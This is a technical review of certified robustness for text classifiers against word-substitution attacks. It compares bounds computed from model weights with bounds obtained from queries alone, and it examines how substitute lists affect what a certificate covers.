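La Malfa and colleagues use existing tools of this kind, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for LSTMs. They choose one or more words and find the largest distance those words can move in embedding space with the label guaranteed not to change.

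Their upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search. The first level of the tree changes one word, the second changes another as well, and so on. The search prioritizes branches where a change has greatly reduced the model's confidence. It takes replacements from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words, and a filter removes those that don't fit the grammar. The search needs only the model's scores, so it would also work through queries.

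On SST, with a standard embedding of 50 numbers per word, the average lower bound for changing a single word was 0.7 percent of the embedding's diameter, the furthest a word can move. The average upper bound was 64.6 percent, about 90 times as high. On IMDB, with another embedding, the averages were 5.5 and 98.6 percent, but the search found a flip for only about 6 percent of the words. For the rest, La Malfa and colleagues used the full diameter, which is not a proven upper bound, so the 98.6 percent mostly reflects failed searches.

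A safe radius in embedding space does not directly give a safe number of word replacements, because some replacements move the text further than others. Suppose one permitted replacement moves its word by 0.6, while two others move theirs by 0.3 and 0.4. Making both of those smaller replacements moves the text by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A safe radius of 0.55 covers this two-word change but not the one-word change of 0.6, so it doesn't prove that d* is at least 2.

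To convert a safe radius into a number of word replacements, the tester also needs a limit on how far one replacement can move a word. If every substitute lies within a distance r of the original word, p replacements move the text by at most r√p. With r = 0.2 and a safe radius of 0.5 for all words together, six replacements are safe, because 0.2 × √6 is 0.49. The radii on SST are much too small for this, since a radius of 0.7 percent of the diameter covers a replacement only if the two words have almost the same representation.

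The conversion is easy when the safe radius for a word is larger than the diameter, because no other word in that position can then flip the label. La Malfa and colleagues proved for some texts that replacing any single word, even with an unrelated one, doesn't change the label. For these texts, d* is at least 2 whatever the substitution lists. However, this worked with small embeddings. On SST, the average lower bound fell from 27.8 percent of the diameter with 5 numbers per word to 0.2 percent with 100.

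### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

The margin is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up in score. If one edit can change it by at most K, then p edits can change it by at most pK, so

d* ≥ margin / K.

With a margin of 7 and K = 3, two edits leave a lead of at least 1, but three might not. The lower bound L is 7/3 rounded up, which is 3.

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, calculates K by multiplying a limit for each layer. Suppose one edit moves the text's representation by at most 2, the convolutional layer can multiply a difference by at most 3, and the final layer can multiply it by at most 0.5. Then K = 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The limit for the convolutional layer is a sum over all positions in its filter, because a changed character affects several of the layer's outputs.

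Each limit covers the worst case for its layer, so the product of the limits can be very large. For ordinarily trained networks on SST2, K was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the method measured distance inside the network, and the method certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps K at 1 or below.

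This lowers accuracy considerably. On AG News, their best network classified 74.8 percent of the texts correctly, while Huang and colleagues reached 89.5 percent with an ordinarily trained character-level network. LipsLev certified 38.8 percent of the texts against one edit, about five eighths of the 62.1 percent that are actually safe. It certified 13.9 percent against two edits. Checking every text was too slow in that case, but a search left 46.5 percent correctly classified, so the true share is between 13.9 and 46.5 percent.

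LipsLev measures distance in single-character edits, so its certified distances are not lower bounds on the number of replaced words. For example, replacing "good" with "fine" takes four edits, so a certificate for two does not cover it.

### Growth bounds

Methods from 2025 and 2026 limit how quickly each output can change as the numbers representing the words change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, collect these limits in a growth bound matrix, with an entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input j. If a word replacement changes each input j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most the sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all inputs.

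Suppose the margin depends on two numbers per word and, at every position, changes by at most 2 per unit change in the first number and 0.5 per unit change in the second. If no replacement changes the first number by more than 0.3 or the second by more than 0.4, one replacement can change the margin by at most 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A margin of 3 therefore stays positive after three replacements, so L = 4. A matrix of such limits could convert changes in embedding space into a number of word replacements in this way, if it covered the whole computation from the words to the final scores.

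Bouri and Saoud derive matrices for convolutional networks, for the LSTM cell and for S4, a newer type of network that also processes text in sequence. They penalize large entries in these matrices during training. The "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3 percent that they report on IMDB is the accuracy that remained after a particle-swarm search, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a certified lower bound. Another search reduced the same LSTM-based network's accuracy to 76.8 percent.

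They also include BERT, which supplies the word representations for a convolutional or LSTM network. The combined system classified 90.6 percent of IMDB texts correctly after a TextFooler attack. But in BERT, replacing one word also changes the representations of the words around it. The matrix covers only the layers after BERT and does not limit how far a replacement can move BERT's output, so it cannot provide a lower bound on d* for the whole system.

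The follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), adds limits on curvature, meaning how quickly the rates of change vary. It covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks. Its bound on the change in an output is the old bound plus a positive term for curvature. The old bound already holds for every input, so the new one is looser.

The curvature limits would help if the first part of the new bound used the actual rate of change at the original text instead of the highest rate anywhere. Suppose the highest rate is 3, the rate at the original text is 1, the curvature is at most 2 and an input changes by 0.5. The old bound is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the new one adds 0.25 for curvature, giving 1.75. Using the actual rate instead gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

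The largest reported gain, 23.4 points, also appears to compare percentages of different sets of texts. On a ten-topic Yahoo collection, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7 percent accuracy under attack for a convolutional network, against 67.3 percent for the earlier method. The 90.7 percent is a share of only the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, which were 63.3 percent of the total, so it comes to about 57 percent of all texts. If the 67.3 percent is a share of all texts, as the 2025 definition suggests, the earlier method did better.

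### Large pretrained models

Researchers who work from queries reply that bounds computed from the weights are too loose for the classifiers people use, or unavailable. The evidence supports much of this. Interval bounds and LipsLev certified almost nothing for ordinarily trained networks, and the good results come from small, specially trained networks. SAFER can certify a smoothed BERT from its outputs alone.

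Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite two methods that verify transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models, against synonym substitutions (Shi and colleagues, 2020; Bonaert and colleagues, 2021). The claim that no such method exists is therefore too strong. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe scaling verification to production models as an open challenge, and say that neither their own method nor that of Huang and colleagues covers transformers.

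One obstacle is that transformers usually split text into tokens (whole words or parts of words). A single typing error can change how a word splits, so one edit may replace several tokens. Another obstacle is that attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the text, so the effect of a small change grows with their size, and no single K holds for all possible inputs. Some limit always exists for a finite list of substitutes, but it may be far larger than any margin.

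The 2025 and 2026 methods have not removed these obstacles. LipsLev adds insertions and deletions, but its tests use networks with a single convolutional layer. The growth-bound papers extend the approach to S4 and to curvature, but they mainly report accuracy under attack. None of the three gives a certified lower bound on d* for a pretrained transformer. If the model runs behind a paid service, only its operator has the weights needed to attempt the calculation.

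## How many queries a lower bound needs

A tester without the weights has to use queries to get a lower bound on d* for the deployed classifier. Checking every text up to some level gives such a bound, but the number of queries soon becomes impractical. Whether a better choice of queries could reduce that number depends on what the tester already knows about the classifier, and with no prior knowledge it can't.

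### Why the tester can't skip a text

In the earlier review with 10 editable words, a single untried text could leave a lower bound unproven. The same is true however the tester chooses the queries, even if each one depends on the earlier answers. Suppose every answer matches the original label, and the tester claims that d* is at least r + 1 but has not tried y, one of the texts at level r or below. The classifier could still give y a different label, which would make the claim false.

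A second classifier that differs from the first only on y would give the same answers, so the tester would choose the same queries and report the same bound. But the bound would be false for the second classifier, because y is within r changes of the input and gets a different label.

To prove a lower bound of r + 1 with certainty, a method must therefore query every text at levels 1 to r. The level-by-level check queries exactly these texts, so no other method can prove the bound with fewer queries unless it assumes something about the classifier. Confidence scores don't help, because the second classifier can also return the same scores as the first on every text except y. Querying texts outside these levels, such as texts with deleted words, doesn't help either.

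### Random queries and a small risk of error

Accepting a small risk of error makes smoothing cheap, but for the deployed classifier it saves almost nothing.

Let M be the number of texts at levels 1 to r, and suppose that exactly one of them flips the label. If the tester draws N different texts at random, the probability of missing that one is 1 − N/M. If the tester may draw the same text twice, the probability of a miss is (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at least as high. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because every answer is the same until the tester finds the flip, and so provides no information about where it is.

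A tester must query at least 99 percent of the texts to always announce the bound when there is no flip and be wrong at most 1 percent of the time when there is one.

Real classifiers probably rarely have just one flip among millions of texts, since similar substitutes tend to have similar effects. But a tester who relies on this is assuming something about the classifier.

### What a query budget can prove

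The table shows the cost for a text with 20 editable words and 20 substitutes for each.

| Level r | Texts at level r | Texts at levels 1 to r | L if none of them flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 2 |
| 2 | 76,000 | 76,400 | 3 |
| 3 | 9,120,000 | 9,196,400 | 4 |
| 4 | 775,200,000 | 784,396,400 | 5 |

A tester can prove L = 2 with 1,000 queries, L = 3 with 100,000, and L = 4 with 10 million. Each further increase of 1 in L takes roughly 100 times as many queries. At 100 queries per second, proving every level up to L = 3 would take 13 minutes, up to L = 4 about a day, and up to L = 5 three months.

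Longer texts and longer synonym lists lower the L that a budget can reach. The budgets in the next table count only the queries for altered texts, since the original adds just one.

| Editable words | Substitutes for each | L with 1,000 | L with 100,000 | L with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With 100 editable words and 50 substitutes for each, there are 12.4 million ways to change one or two words, so even 10 million queries can't rule out a two-word change that flips the classifier's prediction.

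Images reach the same limit sooner. Ruan and colleagues tried four values per pixel on 784-pixel images of digits, and stopped at changing two pixels at a time. Testing every three-pixel change would have taken 5.1 billion altered images for each original image.

Small values of L are still useful when d* is small, as it was for many of the short movie reviews that Yang and colleagues tested. For such texts, the first two levels are enough to determine d*. The texts for which d* remains unknown are mostly those on which the classifier is fairly robust, where a high lower bound would be most useful.

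### NP-hardness is a separate obstacle

Some papers explain the difficulty by saying that the problem is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns computation and applies even to someone who knows all the weights. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves one quickly in all cases.

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who may replace up to a fixed number of words to raise the score of a chosen label as far as possible. They show that finding the best replacements is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target.

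An invented classifier shows how the two problems are connected. Five words have one substitute each, and replacing them adds 14, 23, 31, 46 and 52, respectively, to a total. The label flips only when the total is exactly 100. Only replacing the second, third and fourth words gives that total, so d* is 3. Finding d* is easy with five numbers but can be very hard with hundreds of large ones, even for someone who has the weights and can read every number without sending a query.

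A tester without the weights lacks information that no amount of computing power can supply, namely the labels of texts that nobody has sent to the classifier. The number of queries needed therefore doesn't depend on the unproven conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. That number is already a problem at three or four replacements, whereas Yang and colleagues proved that the computation for a tester with the weights takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of replacements.

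Ruan and colleagues also state a theorem that finding the maximum safe radius is NP-hard, but their proof doesn't establish it. They calculate that a grid search would evaluate the network (1 + 1/ε)^n times for n pixels and a grid spacing of ε. This shows only that grid search is slow in the worst case. To prove NP-hardness, they would have to show that a fast algorithm for their problem would also give a fast algorithm for a problem already known to be NP-hard.

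### What a random sample does show

A tester limited to 1,000 queries can draw 1,000 texts uniformly at random from the 9.2 million at levels 1 to 3. If all 1,000 keep the label, then by the same calculation as for unanimous votes on masked texts, the tester can say with 99.9 percent confidence that fewer than 0.7 percent of the 9.2 million flip the label.

That still allows about 63,000 flips, and the sample gives almost no information about the small changes that matter most for d*. On average, 992 of the 1,000 texts have three changed words and eight have two. There is a 96 percent chance that the sample contains no single-word changes. Even if all 400 single-word changes flipped the label, making d* equal to 1, the sample would probably look the same.

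Sampling each level separately is better. With the same 1,000 queries, the tester can check all 400 texts at level 1 and then draw 600 from level 2. If none flips the label, L is 2 with certainty, and the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that fewer than 1.2 percent of the two-word changes flip it.

The share of flipping texts matters if the changes are accidental, for example when people paraphrase a review without thinking about the classifier, but an attacker searches for flips and needs only one. A tester could in principle sample until the bound on the share allowed for less than one flipping text, but for levels 1 to 3 this would take about 64 million draws, seven times the number needed to check every text once.

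### Classifiers that need only a few queries

The proof that the tester can't skip any text places no restrictions on the classifier. If the tester knows that the classifier belongs to a more limited class, a few well-chosen queries may be enough. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when this happens.

In their setting, a third party, the certifier, can send inputs to a classifier and read the labels. It receives a random sample of inputs and estimates the fraction of the whole population that the classifier gets wrong, either unchanged or after some permitted change. A class of classifiers is certifiable if one procedure with a limited query budget gives a good estimate, with high probability, for every classifier in the class and every population. The estimate is an average over many inputs, whereas d* is defined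 for a single text. But for each input in the sample, the certifier must determine, as our tester does, whether any permitted change flips the label.

In their positive example, the inputs are points in a plane and the classifiers divide the plane with a straight line. A permitted change can move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. If the line cuts off any part of the diamond, it also cuts off at least one corner. The certifier can therefore query only the point and the four corners to determine whether any of the infinitely many permitted changes alters the label.

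If the permitted changes form a disc instead, this no longer works. A disc has no corners, and a line can cut off a sliver between the points the certifier has queried. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no limited number of queries is enough for certifiers that don't use randomness, but they leave the randomized case open.

Tolerant certification relaxes the task. The certifier must report an input as vulnerable if a flip lies within distance 1, and as safe if there is none within distance 1 + γ. If the nearest flip lies between these distances, either answer is acceptable. The certifier can draw a regular polygon that encloses the smaller disc and fits inside the larger one, and query its corners. If they all have the same label as the centre, the line where the label changes misses the polygon and therefore the smaller disc. If a corner has a different label, that corner is a flip within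 distance 1 + γ. For γ = 0.1, a polygon with 8 corners is enough, and for γ = 0.01, 23 are needed.

Some classes can't be certified from queries even with tolerance. Suppose each classifier in a class gives one label to a single point and the other label to all the rest. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity, is 1, so the class is among the simplest possible and is easy to learn. But whatever points the certifier queries, the odd one may be somewhere else, either inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one, so certification is impossible.

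Ashtiani and colleagues call the four corners of the diamond, together with the point itself, a witness set, meaning a set of inputs whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether the original input has a flip nearby. They also give a condition under which a finite witness set exists. Each classifier has a flip region, which is the set of all permitted changes that flip the label. If there are only finitely many smallest possible flip regions, the certifier can query one input from each. Any classifier with a flip has a flip region that contains one of these smallest regions, so at least one query will find a flip.

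If we assume nothing about the text classifier, any text at levels 1 to r could be the only one whose label flips, so each is a smallest region by itself. The witness set must then contain all of these texts, which gives the same count as the proof at the start of this section. A useful assumption about the classifier would have to rule out these isolated flips.

If an attack always sends the same list of queries for a given input and always finds a flip when one exists, then that list is a witness set, and a failed attack proves that no flip exists. Among search methods for text, only exhaustive ones have this guarantee.

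### How many queries an attacker needs

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many queries an attacker needs to reach an easier goal, doing half as well as an attacker who knows the classifier completely. If full knowledge would let an attacker flip 40 percent of the inputs, flipping 20 percent is enough. The attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training examples. After making the queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input.

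The lower bound comes from counting outcomes. With two labels, N queries can produce at most 2^N different sequences of answers, and so lead to at most 2^N plans. If any one plan works against at most one in 1,000 of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker needs at least 990 plans to succeed against 99 percent of them, which takes at least 10 queries.

The bound is higher when the training examples affect the classifier in many unrelated places. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so querying it in one region reveals little about its mistakes in another. For data spread along two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to come close enough to the best possible attack.

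These results measure how hard a classifier's flips are to find, not how far away they are. A text may have a one-word flip that takes an attacker thousands of queries to find, but its d* is still 1. An attacker who gives up without finding a flip therefore provides no lower bound on d*, even if finding one requires many queries in theory.

The difference in goals also explains why attacks can need far fewer queries than certificates. Głuch and Urbanke let the attacker miss half of the vulnerable inputs, whereas Ashtiani and colleagues require a perfect attacker to find a flip wherever one exists. To certify a single text, the tester must rule out even the flip that is hardest to find.

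### Assuming that effects add up

The most convenient assumption for text is that each replacement lowers the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words. This would be true of a classifier that gives every word a number and adds up the numbers. A tester with score access could then measure all 400 single-word changes in the 20-word example, find the largest drop at each position, and add these drops in descending order. The number of drops needed to flip the label would be d*. Proving L = 4 would take 400 queries instead of 9.2 million.

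In the earlier example with four words, replacing A and B, the two words with the largest separate effects, leaves the score at 1 and the label unchanged, so the tester would announce L = 3. But replacing C and D together flips the label, although each lowers the score by only 1 when replaced alone. So d* is 2, and the announced bound is false even though every measurement behind it was correct.

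Spot checks may miss the problem, because five of the six pairs have exactly the score that addition predicts. A tester who tries one pair at random has a one in six chance of noticing it. Replacing all four words in one query would have revealed it here, because the score is −4 instead of the predicted −1. But that query would miss it too if C and D interacted only while A and B stayed unchanged.

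### Diminishing returns

The sum of the separate effects is still a safe estimate if the joint effect never exceeds it. Lei and colleagues study an assumption of this kind, called submodularity. Each set of words has a highest score that the attacker's chosen label can reach when only those words may change. The classifier is submodular if adding a word to a large set never raises this score by more than adding the same word to a smaller set within it.

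Under this assumption, three replacements can't gain more than the sum of the three largest single-word gains. If that sum is less than the attacker needs, L is at least 4.

Submodularity also means that a failed greedy search can rule out every other attack that changes the same number of words. The standard guarantee is that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain for that number of words. Suppose the attacker needs to gain 50 points to flip the label, and greedy search gains 30 by changing three words. The best possible gain is then at most 30/0.632, or about 47 points, so no three-word change flips the label. The guarantee requires the search to find the best combination of substitutes for each set of words it considers, which takes many more queries once several words have changed.

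Lei and colleagues use the result to explain why greedy attacks work and don't derive lower bounds on d* from it. Their proofs of submodularity cover two simplified networks:

- a convolutional network whose windows of words don't overlap and whose final weights are never negative, with only those substitutes allowed that don't lower the output of any filter;
- a recurrent network that carries forward a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly.

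The second network is very different from the 512-unit LSTM attacked in the experiments. The condition on the activation function is also strict. The common choice max(0, x) fails it because its slope increases at zero, and S-shaped functions meet it over only half of their input range.

Lei and colleagues' experiments suggest that interactions between words matter in practice. They attacked a convolutional network, changing up to 20 percent of the words in each news text. A greedy search that replaced one word at a time flipped the classification of 28 percent of the texts, while their own method, which tries combinations of up to five words at once, flipped 45 percent. This doesn't disprove submodularity, since greedy search may fall short of the best result even when submodularity holds. They also note that their network's outputs were partly random, which can obscure the effect of a single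 word.

### When replacements push in only one direction

Assuming monotonicity also saves many queries. Monotonicity means that the substitutes at each position have a fixed order from harmless to damaging, and moving to a more damaging one never restores the original label. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label, and d* is the distance to the nearest one.

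For such a classifier, the tester only has to try the most damaging substitute at each position. With 20 words and 20 substitutes for each, this reduces the first four levels from 784 million texts to 6,195. If the label stays the same when every word is replaced by its most damaging substitute, no permitted combination can change it, so a single query can show that d* is infinite.

The same trick shows which words matter. If a tester suspects that five of a review's 100 editable words decide its label, the tester can leave those five alone, replace the other 95 with their most damaging substitutes and query the classifier with the result. If the label stays the same, any edit that flips it must change at least one of the five, so five queries are enough to clear level 1. To clear level 2, the tester replaces each of the five in turn and looks for the words that decide the label of the new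 text. If there are again five each time, the tester has about 25 pairs to try instead of 4,950, though finding the deciding words also takes queries.

Blanc and colleagues develop this idea into an algorithm that finds the nearest flips with high probability. The number of queries it makes grows only logarithmically with the number of words, but exponentially with d*. The base of the exponential depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is the largest number of words in any possible text that can each flip the label alone.

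A monotone classifier can still have flips that are hard to find. Blanc and colleagues construct one that flips whenever more than Δ words change, and also when one particular set of Δ words changes. With 20 words and Δ = 3, any four changes flip the label, but only one of the 1,140 sets of three does. A tester finds U = 4 immediately. But a tester that makes 100 queries and then guesses has at most a 101/1,140 chance, or about 9 percent, of identifying the right three words. Monotonicity means a tester doesn't have to try every substitute, but it may still have to try nearly every set of positions.

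Ordinary language often breaks the monotonicity assumption. Replacing "excellent" with "fine" weakens the praise in "an excellent film", but it turns "not excellent" into the harsher "not fine". No fixed order of the two words is right for both phrases, so a classifier that handles negation well is unlikely to be monotone.

### Why queries can't confirm the assumption

A tester can't save queries by first confirming one of these assumptions with a few queries and then relying on it. Suppose one batch of queries confirmed the assumption and a second batch, relying on it, proved L = r + 1. Together, the two batches would prove the bound with nothing assumed, so by the argument at the start, they would have to include every text at levels 1 to r.

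This also applies to a limit on how much any one replacement can change the score. A method such as LipsLev can use the weights to calculate a limit that holds for every text, but a tester using queries alone can learn only the largest change seen so far.

Queries can refute an assumption quickly because one counterexample is enough. This could be a replacement that exceeds the supposed limit, a more damaging substitute that restores the original label, or a pair of words that gains more together than the two gain separately. A random sample without violations shows that they are rare, but a single missed violation can hide a label flip.

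Fully confirming monotonicity would take far more queries than the lower bound. A classifier that keeps the label on every text is monotone, but one that flips it on just one text is not, unless that text has the most damaging substitute in every position. To tell these cases apart for 20 words with 20 substitutes each, the tester would have to query every text except the one with all the most damaging substitutes, or about 3 × 10^26 texts.

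The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the classifier works. For example, an operator might disclose that a spam filter adds up a fixed number for each word. The tester could then calculate d* from the scores of the single-word changes, but the result would depend on the operator's description being correct.

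## Which texts and which classifier the guarantee covers

To tell what a certificate rules out, a reader needs to know both the substitution set and the exact classifier. Two testers can correctly report different lower bounds for the same review if one allowed 20 substitutes for each word and the other 50, or if one tested the deployed classifier and the other a smoothed version of it.

### How substitute lists are built

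Most lists come from word vectors. GloVe, a widely used collection, gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. This puts "good" and "bad" close together, because people use both to describe the same things. A correction called counter-fitting moves known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. Testers then compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

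A word's list of substitutes can include every word that meets a similarity threshold, or a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Ye and colleagues let the attacker use any word with a similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words, according to Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, the journal version of the RanMASK paper. Suppose a word's five nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.8 admits three of them, and a fixed list of five admits them all. An unusual word can have no substitutes that meet the threshold, but a fixed-size list would still include its nearest neighbours, even if they are poor matches.

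Two words on the same list may have little to do with each other. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so two synonyms of the same word can be 74 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.28. A certificate for a review generally doesn't cover an attacker who replaces a word, looks up the substitutes for the new word and replaces it again. (SAFER covers some of these chains, because all the words in a small linked group share one perturbation set.)

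Filtering also narrows the guarantee. Sun and Ruan remove words that carry little meaning before choosing which positions can be edited. Zeng and colleagues give the example of changing "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". If a filter has removed "the", the substitution set doesn't include this two-word change, so a tester can clear level 2 without trying it. Cutting a text to its first 50 words also excludes changes to later words from the guarantee, unless the deployed classifier reads only those 50 words too.

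### One more substitute

In Sun and Ruan's example of a "hugely entertaining and uplifting" film, suppose only "entertaining" and "uplifting" can be edited, with "enjoyable" and "amusing" as substitutes for the first and "inspiring" and "heartening" for the second. That makes nine texts, including the original. If the classifier labels all nine positive, d* is infinite. Sun and Ruan found that replacing "entertaining" with "funnier" is enough to flip BERT's label, so adding "funnier" to the substitutes lowers d* from infinity to 1, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

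Adding substitutes to the list can lower d* but never raise it. A lower bound for one list therefore also holds for any shorter list drawn from it, and an upper bound also holds for any longer list that contains it. The lower bound may fail if substitutes are added, and the upper bound may fail if they are removed.

A tester who adds a substitute only has to query the texts that contain the new word. For a text with 20 editable words and 20 substitutes for each, a 21st substitute for one word adds one text at level 1, 380 at level 2 and 68,400 at level 3. Extending a bound of L = 4 to the longer list therefore takes 68,781 queries, compared with 9.2 million for the original check.

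### Whether the tester needs the attacker's list

Jia's and Ye's groups certify robustness only to synonyms from a list that the tester has in advance. Zeng and colleagues call this "not a realistic scenario", because nobody can force attackers to use a particular list. They point out that some attacks generate substitutes with BERT as they go, and others misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, therefore allows any replacement.

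They also attacked SAFER on AG News, after giving it the same synonym table as TextFooler. The results don't show how much sharing the attacker's table helps SAFER in practice. When SAFER counted votes, it still classified 78.6 percent of the texts correctly after TextFooler's attack, but only 63.4 percent after BERT-Attack, which doesn't take its substitutes from the table. DeepWordBug doesn't use the table either, since it misspells words, yet SAFER still classified 78.4 percent correctly after its attack. When SAFER averaged the base model's scores instead, its accuracy was slightly lower after TextFooler (26.1 percent) than after BERT-Attack (29.0 percent).

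Checking each text takes far more queries if the guarantee covers every possible word. With 20 editable words and 50 substitutes for each, levels 1 and 2 contain 476,000 texts in total. If the substitutes can be any word in a 50,000-word vocabulary, level 1 contains a million texts and level 2 contains 475 billion.

RanMASK does not have this drawback, but it covers changes to fewer words. On AG News, with 90 percent of the words masked, the median text was certified against changes to 11.4 percent of its words. SAFER lets the attacker change every word, but only to a listed synonym. A review with 30 words replaced by listed synonyms may therefore be covered only by SAFER, and one with a single unlisted replacement only by RanMASK.

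Very short texts are especially hard to certify by masking. Zeng and colleagues show that no certificate is possible for a text of two words. If a text has three words and each masked copy keeps one, a certificate against one changed word requires more than 83 percent of the vote. Only three copies are possible, so all three must get the same label.

Allowing any replacement word also allows changes that should alter the label. Zeng and colleagues describe a text made up of neutral words and the word "love". A certificate against any single replacement would guarantee that a sentiment classifier still labels this text positive when "hate" replaces "love", which would be an error. Their definition of an attack limits how far the meaning may shift, but they don't use this limit in their proof, so the certificate also covers these changes.

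Which side is right depends on what the test is for. A company that wants its classifier to treat common paraphrases alike can list them without predicting what an attacker will do. Zeng and colleagues' objection is much stronger for a spam filter, because the sender chooses the words and can use ones that aren't listed. Ye and colleagues leave these "out-of-list" attacks to future work, but suggest a naive solution of adding a marker for unknown words to every list. That could work for a classifier that treats all unknown words alike, but BERT splits them into smaller pieces, so two misspellings of a word can affect its output differently.

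### Whether the substitutes keep the meaning

Sun and Ruan print several of the flips that TextVerifier found. The table shows five of them, from BERT and a convolutional network (CNN).

| Classifier | Context | Replacement | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | A film that is "hugely entertaining and uplifting" | "entertaining" → "funnier" | Positive to negative |
| BERT | A legal indictment, "and a fairly effective one at that" | "effective" → "salubrious" | Positive to negative |
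| CNN | "a grief that could lead a man across centuries" | "could" → "gotten" | Positive to negative |
| CNN | Cold symptoms that "sideline you" | "sideline" → "teammates" | Sci/tech to sports |
| CNN | A property company's plan to buy a building | "properties" → "functionality", "companies" → "endeavour" | Business to sci/tech |

Few readers would accept these as synonyms. "Gotten" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and "could" was editable only because the filter had not removed it. In the last example, "Properties" is part of the buyer's name, Tishman Speyer Properties, but the list gives synonyms for "properties" in the sense of characteristics. "Teammates" adds a sports word to an article about colds, so the classifier's switch to the sports label is unsurprising.

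These problems are common. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) found that a large fraction of the words substituted by four widely used methods are invalid. Synonym lists from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, aren't limited to the sense a word has in the sentence. The methods also use a grammar checker, but it misses most wrong verb forms.

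Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading synonym attacks and found that 38 percent of the changes introduced grammatical errors. They then used human judgements to raise the required similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences. Under these stricter rules, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Many published upper bounds are therefore too low for a substitution set that people would accept. But a failed attack doesn't raise the lower bound, so these results don't show that the classifiers are robust to good synonyms.

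To remove bad substitutes from the list, a reviewer should judge every substitute without knowing which ones changed the label. If the reviewer checks only those that changed it, the list shrinks only where the classifier fails, and any classifier will start to look robust. For 20 words with 20 substitutes each, the full review takes 400 judgements.

Even then, replacements that are each acceptable alone can together change a text's meaning. If a review calls a film "great", "superb" and "moving", it stays very favourable when one of these words is made milder, but becomes lukewarm when all three are changed to "good", "decent" and "pleasant". Nobody can read all 9.2 million texts at the first three levels to find such cases.

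### Sentences inside a verified region

Methods that use the weights have a related problem, because they certify regions of embedding space rather than lists of texts. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, tested how often such a region contains a sentence with the wrong meaning. They trained some small networks to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and others to recognize medical questions. They embedded each example sentence with altered versions of it, drew a box around the resulting points and tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

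The proof does not show whether that label is right. One of the questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased it as a question about whether someone enjoys conversation, and dropped the part about whether the chatbot is human. If the box includes the rephrased sentence, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

Two people rated 290 altered sentences. For Vicuna's versions of the chatbot questions, one judged that the original label was still correct in 78 percent of cases and the other in 70 percent. They often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. An automatic filter doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because its results depend on the embedding model. With the same similarity threshold of 0.6, one model kept 67 percent of Vicuna's rewordings of these questions and another kept 82 percent.

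Casadio and colleagues then looked for sentences from the other class inside the verified boxes. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09 percent) contained one. That percentage seems to understate the problem, because the 3,400 include boxes that the verifier could not certify. Only about 22 percent passed, so the share among verified boxes is closer to 0.4 percent. That is still small, but the researchers could detect only sentences they tried. They also left out synonym replacements, so the test doesn't measure how often synonym lists cause this error.

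The verified boxes also left out most of the altered chatbot questions, and a user whose wording falls outside those boxes gets no guarantee. For the same network, the verified boxes contained 21.7 percent of these questions, about the same as the share of boxes that passed. For the altered medical questions, the best result was 70.6 percent.

### From the smoothed classifier to the deployed one

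A certificate for a smoothed classifier doesn't apply to the deployed classifier, even when the two classifiers give the original text the same label. Suppose a review has 10 editable words, and each word and its five substitutes form a closed group. The deployed classifier labels all but one of the 60 million possible texts negative, and the exception differs from the original in a single word, so the deployed classifier's d* is 1. A smoothed classifier that replaces each word with a random member of its group draws from the same distribution whichever of these texts it is given. The exception has about a 1 in 60 million chance of being drawn, so the smoothed label is always negative and the smoothed classifier's d* is infinite.

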